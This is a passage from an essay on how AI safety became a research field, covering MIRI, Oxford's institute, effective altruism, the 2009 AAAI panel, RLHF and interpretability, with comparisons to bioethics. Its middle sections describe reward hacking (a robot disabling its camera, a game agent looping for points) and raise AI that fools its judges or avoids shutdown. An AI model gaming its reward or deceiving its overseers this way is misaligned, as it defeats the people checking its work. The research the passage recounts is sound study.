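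The model is a scenario, not a forecast, and some of its numbers already look low. It uses $0.22 billion for the field's funding in 2025, about half of what Coefficient's two funds gave, although a narrower definition of AI safety explains part of the gap. The warning about concentrated funding is more convincing. In the main scenario, Anthropic's founders provide 54 percent of the money and the OpenAI Foundation provides the rest, so researchers who study the risks of these companies' models would depend on wealth that rises and falls with the companies' value.

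## How much did existing organizations decide?

In 1997, a donor who wanted to fund AI safety research would have had to persuade someone to start it, but by 2015 people were already doing it. In the years between, a few small organizations kept asking whether people could control very capable machines. These organizations deserve credit for the later field if its researchers used what they supplied and would not have got it elsewhere.

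### The small institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of these organizations, the Singularity Institute, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to the institute, which has called itself MIRI since 2013, its original goal was to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. By about 2003, Yudkowsky had realized that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute had shifted most of its research to that problem. Nothing in this history suggests that Deep Blue or any other frightening machine had much to do with this change.

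For several years the institute mostly wrote and talked. Open Philanthropy describes the institute's early work as writing for the public, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting the Singularity Summit conference. About 600 people attended the second summit, in San Francisco, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, which led to the community blog LessWrong. The institute moved to technical research only in 2013.

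Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. James Martin funded it with a small part of the more than £70 million he gave the university that year, which was its largest donation up to then. *The misfit prodigy* repeats a story that Martin was "blown away" by hearing Bostrom talk about existential risk.

According to Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that money bought little. The institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, and the staff sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. They still published 40 journal papers in under two years.

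AI became a main subject of the institute almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks in general, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI and passed around an early manuscript of the book. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind. Watson's match came a month later and AlphaGo's five years later, so neither can explain the change of direction.

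Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Musk advised, was also at work by January 2015.

### What they had ready

Krauthammer said in 1997 that machines might grow beyond human control, but he had no precise account of how. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces much of the later account to Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

Two of Bostrom's ideas did a lot of the work. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a very clever machine need not want anything that people would consider sensible. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals give a machine the same reasons to gather resources and to avoid being switched off. (It develops an earlier argument by Omohundro about the "drives" of AI systems.)

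Bostrom combined them in a story about paperclips. Suppose a superintelligent machine has to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it counts again. Each recount makes success very slightly more probable, which gives the machine a reason to turn the whole planet into equipment for counting paperclips. The story is useful even to people who reject it, because its reasoning is much easier to dispute in detail than that of Krauthammer's essay. A skeptic can ask why the machine would maximize a probability at all, and Burden and colleagues question whether advanced AI must behave that way.

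The organizations' influence is hard to separate from Bostrom's. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough credits the institute with introducing the concept of existential risk. But the institute's own list of papers includes Bostrom's 2002 article on the subject, which predates the institute by three years. The institute's contribution was more likely the five years it gave him to write *Superintelligence* and the colleagues who read his drafts.

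It also gave people their first jobs in the subject. It hired Daniel Dewey as a technical AI safety researcher in 2012, and three years later he was helping to run the grant competition Musk funded. Another of its researchers, Anders Sandberg, was on the panel where Stuart Russell raised the subject at an AI conference in August 2013. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, lists a former president of the main AI society and the driverless-car developer Sebastian Thrun among the other speakers, and remembers the discussion as "intense but cordial". A month later Russell gave the keynote at a conference in Oxford that Bostrom's institute hosted. Russell and the institute were therefore in contact before he warned the public, but these dates don't show who persuaded whom.

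MIRI's most valuable contact may have been Holden Karnofsky, who thought it was doing badly. In October 2013 he, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei met MIRI's leaders. Karnofsky opened the conversation, which MIRI (2014) published, by explaining that the three of them often complained to one another about MIRI's bad strategy. Yudkowsky replied that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". By the time Karnofsky relied on Steinhardt's and Amodei's judgment in 2016, the three had been arguing about the subject for at least two and a half years, partly because MIRI had given them something to disagree with.

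### Effective altruism

Effective altruists brought AI safety a steady supply of recruits. Their career-advice organization, 80,000 Hours, publishes job listings and compares causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Neglectedness is an unusual criterion because it gives people who follow the advice an extra reason to join when interest in a problem declines, as Downs expected it to. A field that recruits this way can grow between alarms, as AI safety did when press coverage fell after 2018.

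The same reasoning should eventually lead people to work on something else. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, argues in an interview on the podcast Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*) that AI safety is no longer neglected because so much money has gone into it.

Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They started in 2022 by looking at who received grants from the FTX Future Fund, and also interviewed people in the field. They concluded that effective altruists, people worried about existential risk and AI safety researchers had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

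The study describes four activities that hold this community together:

- Web forums and career advice bring in newcomers and tell them which jobs matter.
- Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive make the work seem urgent.
- Research papers turn moral convictions into technical problems. Many appear on the forums without peer review, and other members quickly build on them.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on problems that the community has chosen.

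Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical newcomer as a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Members take the community's ideas into the companies, universities and policy organizations they join. Ahmed told Overthink that newcomers share a small canon of books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, who worked at Bostrom's institute. A student alarmed by AlphaGo or ChatGPT could therefore find something to read and people to argue with the same evening, which would have been much harder in 1997.

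Ahmed worries that such people think too much alike. Most of the people the researchers noticed came from computing, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, and some came from philosophy. Ahmed said the community was less interdisciplinary than its reputation and had "very limited ways of knowing", and accused it of picking convenient pieces out of philosophy and geopolitics. Members are rarely asked what everyone would lose if they are wrong. But Ahmed also found most of the interviewees earnest, and noted that not all considered themselves effective altruists.

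The worry is reasonable, but the study may exaggerate it by starting with the FTX Future Fund. The fund belonged to effective altruists, so its grantees were probably closer to the movement than the average safety researcher. A search that began with university laboratories might have found more variety.

One small test bears on whether the field checks its own work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With no successes in n papers, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval Navaie used is:

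1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 13.84 ≈ 28 percent

So the practice could still occur in up to about a quarter of such papers. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded the papers alone and didn't compare them with ordinary AI papers, which may be no better. The result therefore doesn't show that a closed community is to blame.

### A sociologist's advice

MIRI was interested in machines and also in how to change a discipline. Muehlhauser, who interviewed Scott Frickel for MIRI, summarized the theory of scientific/intellectual movements and then asked who would use such research to solve real problems.

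Frickel answered that the theory was a bit like a recipe whose product was still under development. The obvious users were academics who wanted to change the direction of their own field. He told them not to expect the best idea to win by itself, because "winning ideas are ideas whose champions strategically organize support". His example was climate change, where scientists had good data and a theory to explain it, but their opponents had organized first.

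This is close to what Bostrom's institute thought it was doing. Sandberg defines field-building as convincing other researchers that a topic deserves study, showing that they can make progress on it, writing research agendas, setting up organizations and directing money to them. Much of this also appears in Frickel and Gross's conditions for a successful movement. Still, one interview shows only that MIRI was curious about the theory. The 2015 conference and its open letter seem to apply Frickel's advice, but another organization ran them, and sensible organizers could have thought of both without reading sociology.

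### The panel that reassured people

An existing organization can also calm public alarm. In 2008 the society that had held the Deep Blue workshop, by then renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The association's president was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who later counted newspaper articles with Fast. He told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because technologists and worried people were getting louder about intelligent machines.

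Unlike MIRI, the panel had well-known AI researchers and the backing of an established organization. AAAI lists 25 members, including Thrun, Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, and its photograph of the meeting at Asilomar on February 21 and 22, 2009, shows 19 of them. Horvitz chose the place partly to recall a famous 1975 meeting there, where biologists discussed the dangers of moving genes between organisms.

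Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* reported in August 2009 that the panel's members generally doubted that machines would design ever better machines in an "intelligence explosion", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The members wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study its likelihood. But the group examining these fears also proposed telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability.

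Their skepticism was understandable in 2009. The biologists of 1975 had just learned to modify genetic material and had halted some of their own experiments. AI had no comparable breakthrough, and Horvitz and Selman wrote that researchers found its progress somewhat disappointing.

The panel was also less united than the summary suggests. David McAllester, who chaired the group on loss of control, thought computers might outthink people within a couple of decades and definitely would at some point, according to Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). The panel was generally calm, but the New York Times opened its front-page story with scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" and were debating limits on research, and mentioned only later that they mostly discounted superintelligence. Fast and Horvitz found that press coverage of AI began to rise sharply soon after this story,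 so the panel may have helped draw attention to the subject even though it wanted to reassure people.

No research field followed. Horvitz and Selman reprinted the interim report in 2012 and noted that the final report had still not appeared. In a reply printed with it, Itamar Arel warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

The panel probably dampened the alarm in two ways. A student wondering whether loss of control was a serious subject could now read that leading researchers thought it unlikely. And panel members who became more concerned could turn to other subjects. Mitchell told The New York Times that the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others collect. Nobody can know how many people the panel discouraged, because someone who decided against a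 career in AI safety in 2009 left no record of it.

Professional societies have an obvious reason to be reassuring, since their members do the work that frightens people. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014) lists among its questions for study whether anxiety about losing control might slow or stop valuable AI research. That concern is honest, but it differs from Yudkowsky's.

The panel did have one lasting result, a hundred-year study at Stanford University. Horvitz had found the panel too short for the questions it raised, and he proposed the study early in 2014. Stanford accepted in June. A new group of experts was to report every five years. Horvitz's list of 18 possible topics included loss of control, as well as law, warfare and neuroscience. The plan provided for committees and reports, but not for researchers who would spend their careers on any one topic.

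The main difference between this panel and Bostrom's institute at Oxford seems to be that a few people at the institute had salaries that let them keep thinking about the question after newspapers stopped covering it. The 25 panel members were more eminent than Bostrom's three colleagues, but they all had other work to go back to.

### How many people?

The field has no membership list, so its size has to be estimated. MIRI and Bostrom's institute together spent $1.75 million in 2014, which would have paid for about 17 people if each cost $100,000, though that figure is only a guess. Many of the 50 or more programs that existed by 2016 were tiny, and even OpenAI's had at most about 1.5 full-time researchers.

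By May 2024 the British government's institute alone had more than 30 technical researchers, probably more than the whole field had employed ten years earlier. Safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture cost an estimated $32 million a year, enough for about 107 people at $300,000 each, the cost per researcher assumed for OpenAI in 2016. If salaries had risen since then, the teams were smaller.

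The best clue to the number of safety researchers in 2025 is the 1,282 safety papers that *Whose Safety?* found at major AI conferences. If a paper had five authors on average and each author appeared on two or three papers, between 2,100 and 3,200 people wrote them. Both averages are assumptions. Many of these people presumably spent most of their time on other work, so the number of full-time researchers must be a good deal lower.

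### Founders who were overtaken

The Asilomar panel is the best evidence that the small institutes mattered. Leading AI researchers had considered loss of control with little help from MIRI or Oxford and had mostly set it aside. They might have kept doing so for years without the institutes.

But AI changed a great deal soon afterward. Burden and colleagues credit both the neural network boom that began in 2012 and *Superintelligence* with attracting researchers and money to the subject. The new systems also let researchers run experiments where before they had only theory. Neural networks would have improved without Bostrom's book, and some of the people watching would surely have started to worry.

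Without MIRI and Bostrom, AI researchers might have worried about something else. Belfield's list of organizations that AI researchers set up includes a group on fairness in machine learning (December 2014), the Algorithmic Justice League (2016) and the AI Now Institute (2017). These groups focused mainly on bias and other present harms. Their history suggests that new research on the harms of AI didn't depend on MIRI or Bostrom, but that research on loss of control may have. This partly answers Walder's complaint that theories about resources can't explain what a movement wants. AI safety researchers study loss of control partly because the people already in the field when funding arrived had spent a decade on that question.

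Bostrom's institute could also have led people to worry about AI's effect on jobs. Sandberg counts the Oxford program that produced Frey and Osborne's study of job automation among the institute's own projects. That work moved to separate programs on employment, and the institute kept working on superintelligence.

Neither organization led the field for long after it began to grow. MIRI's leaders became pessimistic about its technical research in 2020. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject popular, they shifted much of their effort to informing the public. MIRI now argues that companies should stop developing AI until someone has solved the problem, and it considers its earlier efforts a failure.

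Sandberg says the Future of Humanity Institute had always meant to hand its subjects on to others once they were established. But it didn't choose when to close. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020 and later decided not to renew its researchers' contracts. The institute shut on April 16, 2024, less than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, while the British government was hiring people to work on some of the same questions. The number of AI safety papers kept rising the next year.

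## How much depended on having problems that researchers could work on?

The researchers who overtook MIRI and Bostrom's institute mostly ran experiments on programs that learn. Many of those experiments go back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of problems from June 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The paper described five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident and suggested experiments on each. Six people wrote it, including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, the three friends whose judgment Karnofsky had relied on that spring.

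"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said little about superintelligence. It argued that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, and that such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. Its running example was a robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
| --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
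| Reward hacking | Cover up messes instead of cleaning them |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers, because people can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

### From a fear to an experiment

Bostrom feared that a very capable machine would pursue a badly chosen goal. Nobody could test that in 2016, because no such machine existed. But every reinforcement learning program also has a goal, the reward its designer wrote, and researchers already knew that programs sometimes succeeded in ways nobody intended. In one older experiment, a program evolved a circuit to keep time, and the circuit turned out to be a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby PC. This suggested the narrower question of when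 a program maximizes its written reward without doing the job, and how to prevent that.

Amodei and colleagues looked for general causes, because without them each case would just be one designer's mistake. A robot may see only part of the office it has to clean. A measure that normally accompanies good work may no longer do so once a program maximizes it, so a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain. Some physical part of the machine also has to compute the reward, and a capable machine could tamper with that part.

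A student could test the bad-eyesight version in a simulation. In each 100-step run, a robot gets one point for every step in which its camera shows no mess. A robot that spends 20 steps cleaning everything earns 80 points. A robot that spends one step switching off its camera earns 99 and cleans nothing, so a standard learning program will tend to learn to switch off the camera. The student records the points and the messes left, then tries a remedy. Capping the reward at 80 points doesn't help, because the two robots then score the same. Anyone can rerun the experiment and count the messes, but nobody could test Krauthammer's worry this way.

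Later that year, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real case. A program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

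*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) then offered small simulated environments for testing reward gaming, side effects, safe exploration and similar problems. Standard learning programs earned the visible reward quite well but failed the tests in which that reward left out part of what the designers wanted, as expected, since they had no mechanism for handling such problems. The environments were useful mainly because different teams could compare remedies on the same tests.

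A boat going round in circles shows that a program can exploit a badly written reward, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence because it doesn't show that people would be unable to stop a more capable program. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) nevertheless credit the 2016 list of problems with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. They link side effects to Bostrom's paperclip scenario, and scalable oversight to the problem of supervising a superintelligent machine.

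David Krueger, who helped plan the British taskforce's research, thinks this was partly political. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that people worried about extinction adopted the label "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by broadening it to include things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example and thinks the effort partly worked. This is roughly what Frickel and Gross's proposition about framing predicts. The broader label also brought in people who did not share the original worry. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director in the British government, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher.

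### Learning from human feedback

One cause of reward hacking is that designers often can't write down what they want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge a program's behavior instead. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The program then practices to maximize the predicted reward, which produces new clips for the person to compare.

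If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Equal totals give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula fits the choices people made. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving an estimate of who will win.

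With 700 comparisons, the programs nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. It was unclear how to write a reward for a backflip, but the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and with real human feedback the program never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. But the method was cheap, since training on one Atari game took about five hours of human labor, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, and about $25 of computing.

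The remedy also produced a new case of the original problem. In one test, the researchers replaced the human judges with automatic ones that followed the game's real score, and collected judgments only at the start of training. A program playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley forever. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the program learns. Research on a workable problem tends to continue this way, with researchers learning from each failure what to test next.

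The method works only where people can recognize good behavior. A machine that could fool its judges would earn high rewards for looking good, and such a machine is closer to what Bostrom feared. Christiano knew this and intended the method as a first step toward training AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. He later recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training with expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper difficulties.

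OpenAI soon tried the method on language models. Geoffrey Irving, later a research director at the British institute, started a larger team for this in 2018, and it finished its first project in 2019. The company later used human feedback in its products, including ChatGPT. By one count, the number of preprints on the method and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025.

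That is a 71-fold increase, but most of it came late. Four years after the backflips, the count was still only 25. It then rose more than sixfold between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The method was cheap and its recipe was published, but it apparently attracted few people until there was a popular product to improve.

### What keyword counts can show

Such a count can show that more papers use certain words and roughly when the increase began, but not what the researchers were worried about. Someone who wants a chatbot to write livelier emails may use the same method and words as someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe. The search also included direct preference optimization, a variant introduced only in 2023, so part of the growth comes from new vocabulary. Research on learning from human ratings and rankings goes back to at least 2011, and the search terms probably miss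 some of it.

The choice of search terms can greatly change the count. An early version searched for the bare word "interpretability", which matched so much ordinary machine learning work that dropping the term cut the total severalfold. The names researchers use for their work also change. Krueger reports that a researcher recently told him "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

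Careful screening fixes some of this. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened 2,783 papers and kept 383. But the largest group they kept dealt with noisy or unusual data, which is an old engineering problem. They also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where a lot of AI safety research appears. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 216 keywords and then had a language model judge the matches, which left 6,442 on safety or ethics, so their count depends on both the keywords and the model's judgment. Every method requires deciding what counts as AI safety, so the direction of a large change is more reliable than its size.

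### Something to dissect

Campbell said nobody could know for sure why Deep Blue had chosen a move. He was referring to its search, which involved too many calculations for anyone to retrace. The rest of the program was hand-tuned scoring rules, and a researcher who studied those would have learned only what the engineers already knew.

Nobody writes such rules for a neural network. Training sets huge numbers of internal values, and at first even the designers don't know what those values do. This makes the network more mysterious than Deep Blue but a better subject for research, because anyone with a copy can feed it inputs, record what happens inside, change one part and run it again.

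Chess provides an almost direct comparison. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined its network for ideas that human players use, such as king safety or mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They recorded the network's internal values z for many positions and looked for weights w and a constant b that would predict a concept's value c:

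c ≈ w · z + b

Researchers call this a probe. They also tried to predict the concept directly from the board. If the internal values predict the concept better than the board does, the network has computed something relevant to it.

AlphaZero's network had acquired many of the concepts. By repeating the test for each layer and at different stages of training, McGrath and colleagues also found when it acquired each one. Early on, its judgment of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had, and subtler matters such as king safety became important only later. Programmers had already written many of the definitions the researchers needed into conventional chess programs. Researchers could find mobility in those programs by reading the code, but they had to search for it inside AlphaZero.

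McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe shows only a correlation, so the network might contain information about mobility without using it to choose a move. Still, the work soon led to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human games lack and had four of the world's top grandmasters study them from example positions.

Interpretability research grew only partly out of AI safety. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), language-processing researchers were examining how neural networks represent grammar by 2016. They had a popular workshop by 2018 and their own track at a major conference by 2020, so they would count as a small research community even without any public alarm about AI. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for a different line of work, on image recognition. He wanted to distinguish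 this work from the usual technique of highlighting the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer.

Olah's colleagues turned to language models in 2021. One of their best-known findings is that when a model continues a pattern such as ABABA, some components find an earlier A and others pick up the B that came after it. Many newcomers to this work hoped that understanding language models would reduce existential risk. They published mostly on blogs and forums, and often didn't know the older research. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), language researchers accused them of rediscovering existing methods, and the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

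Saphra and Wiegreffe think the newcomers' energy and resources made the whole subject popular, even though their methods were less novel than they believed. The number of interpretability preprints grew roughly tenfold between 2021 and 2025, about as fast as the number of AI safety preprints in general.

### MIRI's ideal agents

MIRI had chosen a very different kind of problem. Its mathematical research, known as agent foundations, studied how an ideal reasoner should think and act. For example, it examined what probability such a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it has neither proved nor disproved. MIRI hoped to understand a perfect agent before anyone built a powerful one.

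This research had an established organization and millions of dollars behind it, but new projects became rare after 2021, even before MIRI turned to informing the public. Organization and money were evidently not enough to keep a line of research growing.

MIRI's work was tractable in that other people could check a proof at least as well as an experiment, but they had more trouble checking whether a theorem about an ideal agent applied to the neural networks that companies were building. Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. By 2020 many researchers expected powerful AI to come from large neural networks, if it came at all. A student who studied reward hacking could use the same software as the rest of the department and learn skills that technology companies wanted.

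MIRI's agenda lost ground, but that doesn't show it was wrong. Some of its questions may turn out to matter a great deal, and researchers can make steady progress on a problem that doesn't matter. Keyword counts are an especially poor measure here, because the phrase "agent foundations" hardly appears in preprints before 2024, more than a decade after MIRI turned to technical research.

### Did the technology do the work?

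Perhaps the problems were workable, and people kept caring about them, mainly because the technology kept advancing. IBM retired Deep Blue, and Watson was a commercial disappointment. Language models can do many kinds of work, reach an enormous public and improve every few months, which gives people little time to lose interest in the risks. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that November that public models could complete half of a set of software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the comparable length was about an hour, on easier tasks.

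*Concrete Problems* supports this explanation. It suggests that researchers had neglected side effects and reward hacking because a program may need to be quite sophisticated before these problems become dangerous. It also mentions a proposal from more than twenty years earlier to formalize Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that robots must not harm humans. Researchers therefore had a technical version of the worry before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The proposal mainly concerned classical planning, an older approach in which programs work out a sequence of actions from explicit descriptions of the world.

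Krueger's recollections also support this. He was surprised by how few AI researchers took up safety out of curiosity, even though it offered the kind of new, fundamental problems that scientists usually like. Around 2016, people at conferences politely called his work cool and then went back to their own. From 2020 on, models such as GPT-3 could clearly do more than people could easily get them to do. Getting them to follow instructions became commercially valuable, and within a few years nearly everyone in the field accepted that alignment was a real technical problem. From 2021, and increasingly in 2022, established professors asked him what to do about the risk of extinction.

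This is one participant's memory, and Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, has a reason to present it as vindication. But his account fits the dates in the count of papers on human feedback. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also assume that the spread of deep learning explains part of the growth they found after 2016.

The explanation fits 2015 and 2016 less well. Musk's grants drew many applicants, and dozens of organizations had safety programs by the end of 2016, years before a chatbot had a mass audience. Widespread use of AI therefore can't have been necessary for the field to start, though continued progress may have been. Image recognition, video game playing and Go had all improved quickly, and *Concrete Problems* opened with these advances. The problems it described were already available to researchers when language models arrived, but the far larger growth after 2021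 owed much more to commercial use.

The two causes are hard to separate completely because safety research also changed the technology. One critic of Christiano argued that human feedback was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that human feedback had done as much for AI development as a $10 billion investment by setting off a race between companies. Christiano replied that GPT-3 had already improved in other ways and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use. He thought training it on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. If the critic was even partly right, research on a workable safety problem helped produce the advance that then made safety research popular.

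### Can money make a problem workable?

Money can also make a problem look more tractable than it originally was. Christiano and colleagues used the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, which tested it on much simpler tasks. Their main contribution was making it work with modern neural networks. The $36 for labor and $25 for computing covered one training run, not the salaries of experienced researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Applying the method to language models then required a lot of new infrastructure, and this took about 2.5 times as long as Christiano had estimated.

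Something similar happened in interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants, and that since 2021 a training program in Berkeley has brought in people from outside machine learning. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability attracts people because students need advisors, funders need grant recipients and "there is free pizza". Researchers who had done similar work for years began to use the new label, although *Unboxing the Black Box* expresses doubt that universities have adopted it widely.

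But research didn't always start with money. The CoastRunners experiment needed only an existing game and a learning program, and language researchers had begun studying neural networks before safety donors took much interest in the subject. MIRI's experience suggests that funding can't turn every problem into a research field, though it isn't a fair test because MIRI's budget was never close to a large AI company's.

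## Do other fields, inside and outside AI, show the same pattern?

The four causes were drawn from the four machines, so a fair test needs other cases. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, collected several for Open Philanthropy, including one clear success (bioethics) and two disappointments (cryonics and molecular nanotechnology). Adding the American alarm about automation in the 1960s and research on algorithmic fairness to these three gives five cases.

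Muehlhauser, who had earlier interviewed Frickel for MIRI, had a stake in the findings. Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety and wanted to know how to make it grow. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. He looked into bioethics fairly thoroughly but calls his accounts of the other fields rough impressions.

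He concluded mainly that the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. His choice of cases probably makes these methods look more effective than they are, since few people write histories of workshops that failed to produce a field.

The cases do show that fields can grow in different ways. The John A. Hartford Foundation spent $451 million on American geriatrics, the medical care of older people, and Muehlhauser mentions no public alarm behind it. Environmentalism grew with public concern. The share of Americans who wanted the government to pay more attention to pollution rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970, and about half of 30 leading environmental organizations were founded between 1967 and 1973. Foundations gave seed money to nearly all the new ones, but the largest organizations came to rely mostly on individuals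 and small donors.

### Bioethics and the missing authority

Americans long assumed that doctors were the authorities on medical ethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that medical skill couldn't settle. Doctors mostly saw these questions as a distraction from treating patients. Theologians, philosophers and others began to work on the questions full-time and came to call themselves bioethicists.

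Muehlhauser draws heavily on a 2013 history by Robert Baker, who asked why this happened in the United States when European doctors had the same new treatments. Baker argues that the American Medical Association had given up its authority by leaving each doctor, from 1903 until the 1970s, to interpret the profession's ethical standards. Courts, legislators and officials who wanted guidance got little from the profession, so they asked outsiders. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the doctors' association itself negotiated the rules for euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in any major decision.

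This comparison comes close to Mill's method of difference, because the technology was much the same in both places but the profession behaved differently, though the countries also differed in plenty of other ways. It also fits what happened after Watson, when economists themselves took up the question of jobs.

Philanthropists paid for much of the early work in bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969, hired researchers, ran workshops and published what became the leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million to set up an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years, the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists gave $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. His impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without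 this money, though he says it's hard to know.

The most notorious scandal, the Tuskegee study, became public too late to start the field. US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and the press revealed this in 1972, after both institutes had opened. Like AlphaGo, the scandal strengthened the case of people who were already at work.

Bioethics then spread quickly through medical schools. In a 1972 survey of 102 American schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Doctors hadn't written a textbook because there had been no market for one, so instructors used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which came out of the Kennedy Institute. As a result, a generation of doctors learned the subject in the bioethicists' terms. Hospitals changed even faster. In a 1983 survey of larger hospitals,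 about 4 percent had an ethics committee. Two years later, after a presidential commission had published a model law for such committees, 60 percent of hospitals had one.

Bioethics doesn't fit well with the idea that alarm becomes a research field when its questions are tractable. No experiment can show whether a family should be allowed to ask doctors to switch off a ventilator, and two careful bioethicists may never agree. But hospitals still have to decide, and such cases keep coming. Bioethicists had regular work because other people needed answers, even if nobody could check them.

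### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics companies, which freeze people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them, preserved only about 250 people in roughly half a century. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build almost anything by putting atoms in exact positions. Both ideas began as promises rather than alarms, so they are evidence only about whether money and organization can build a field.

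They had some of each. Philanthropists largely kept both going, and Drexler helped found the Foresight Institute. But neither idea attracted much scientific interest.

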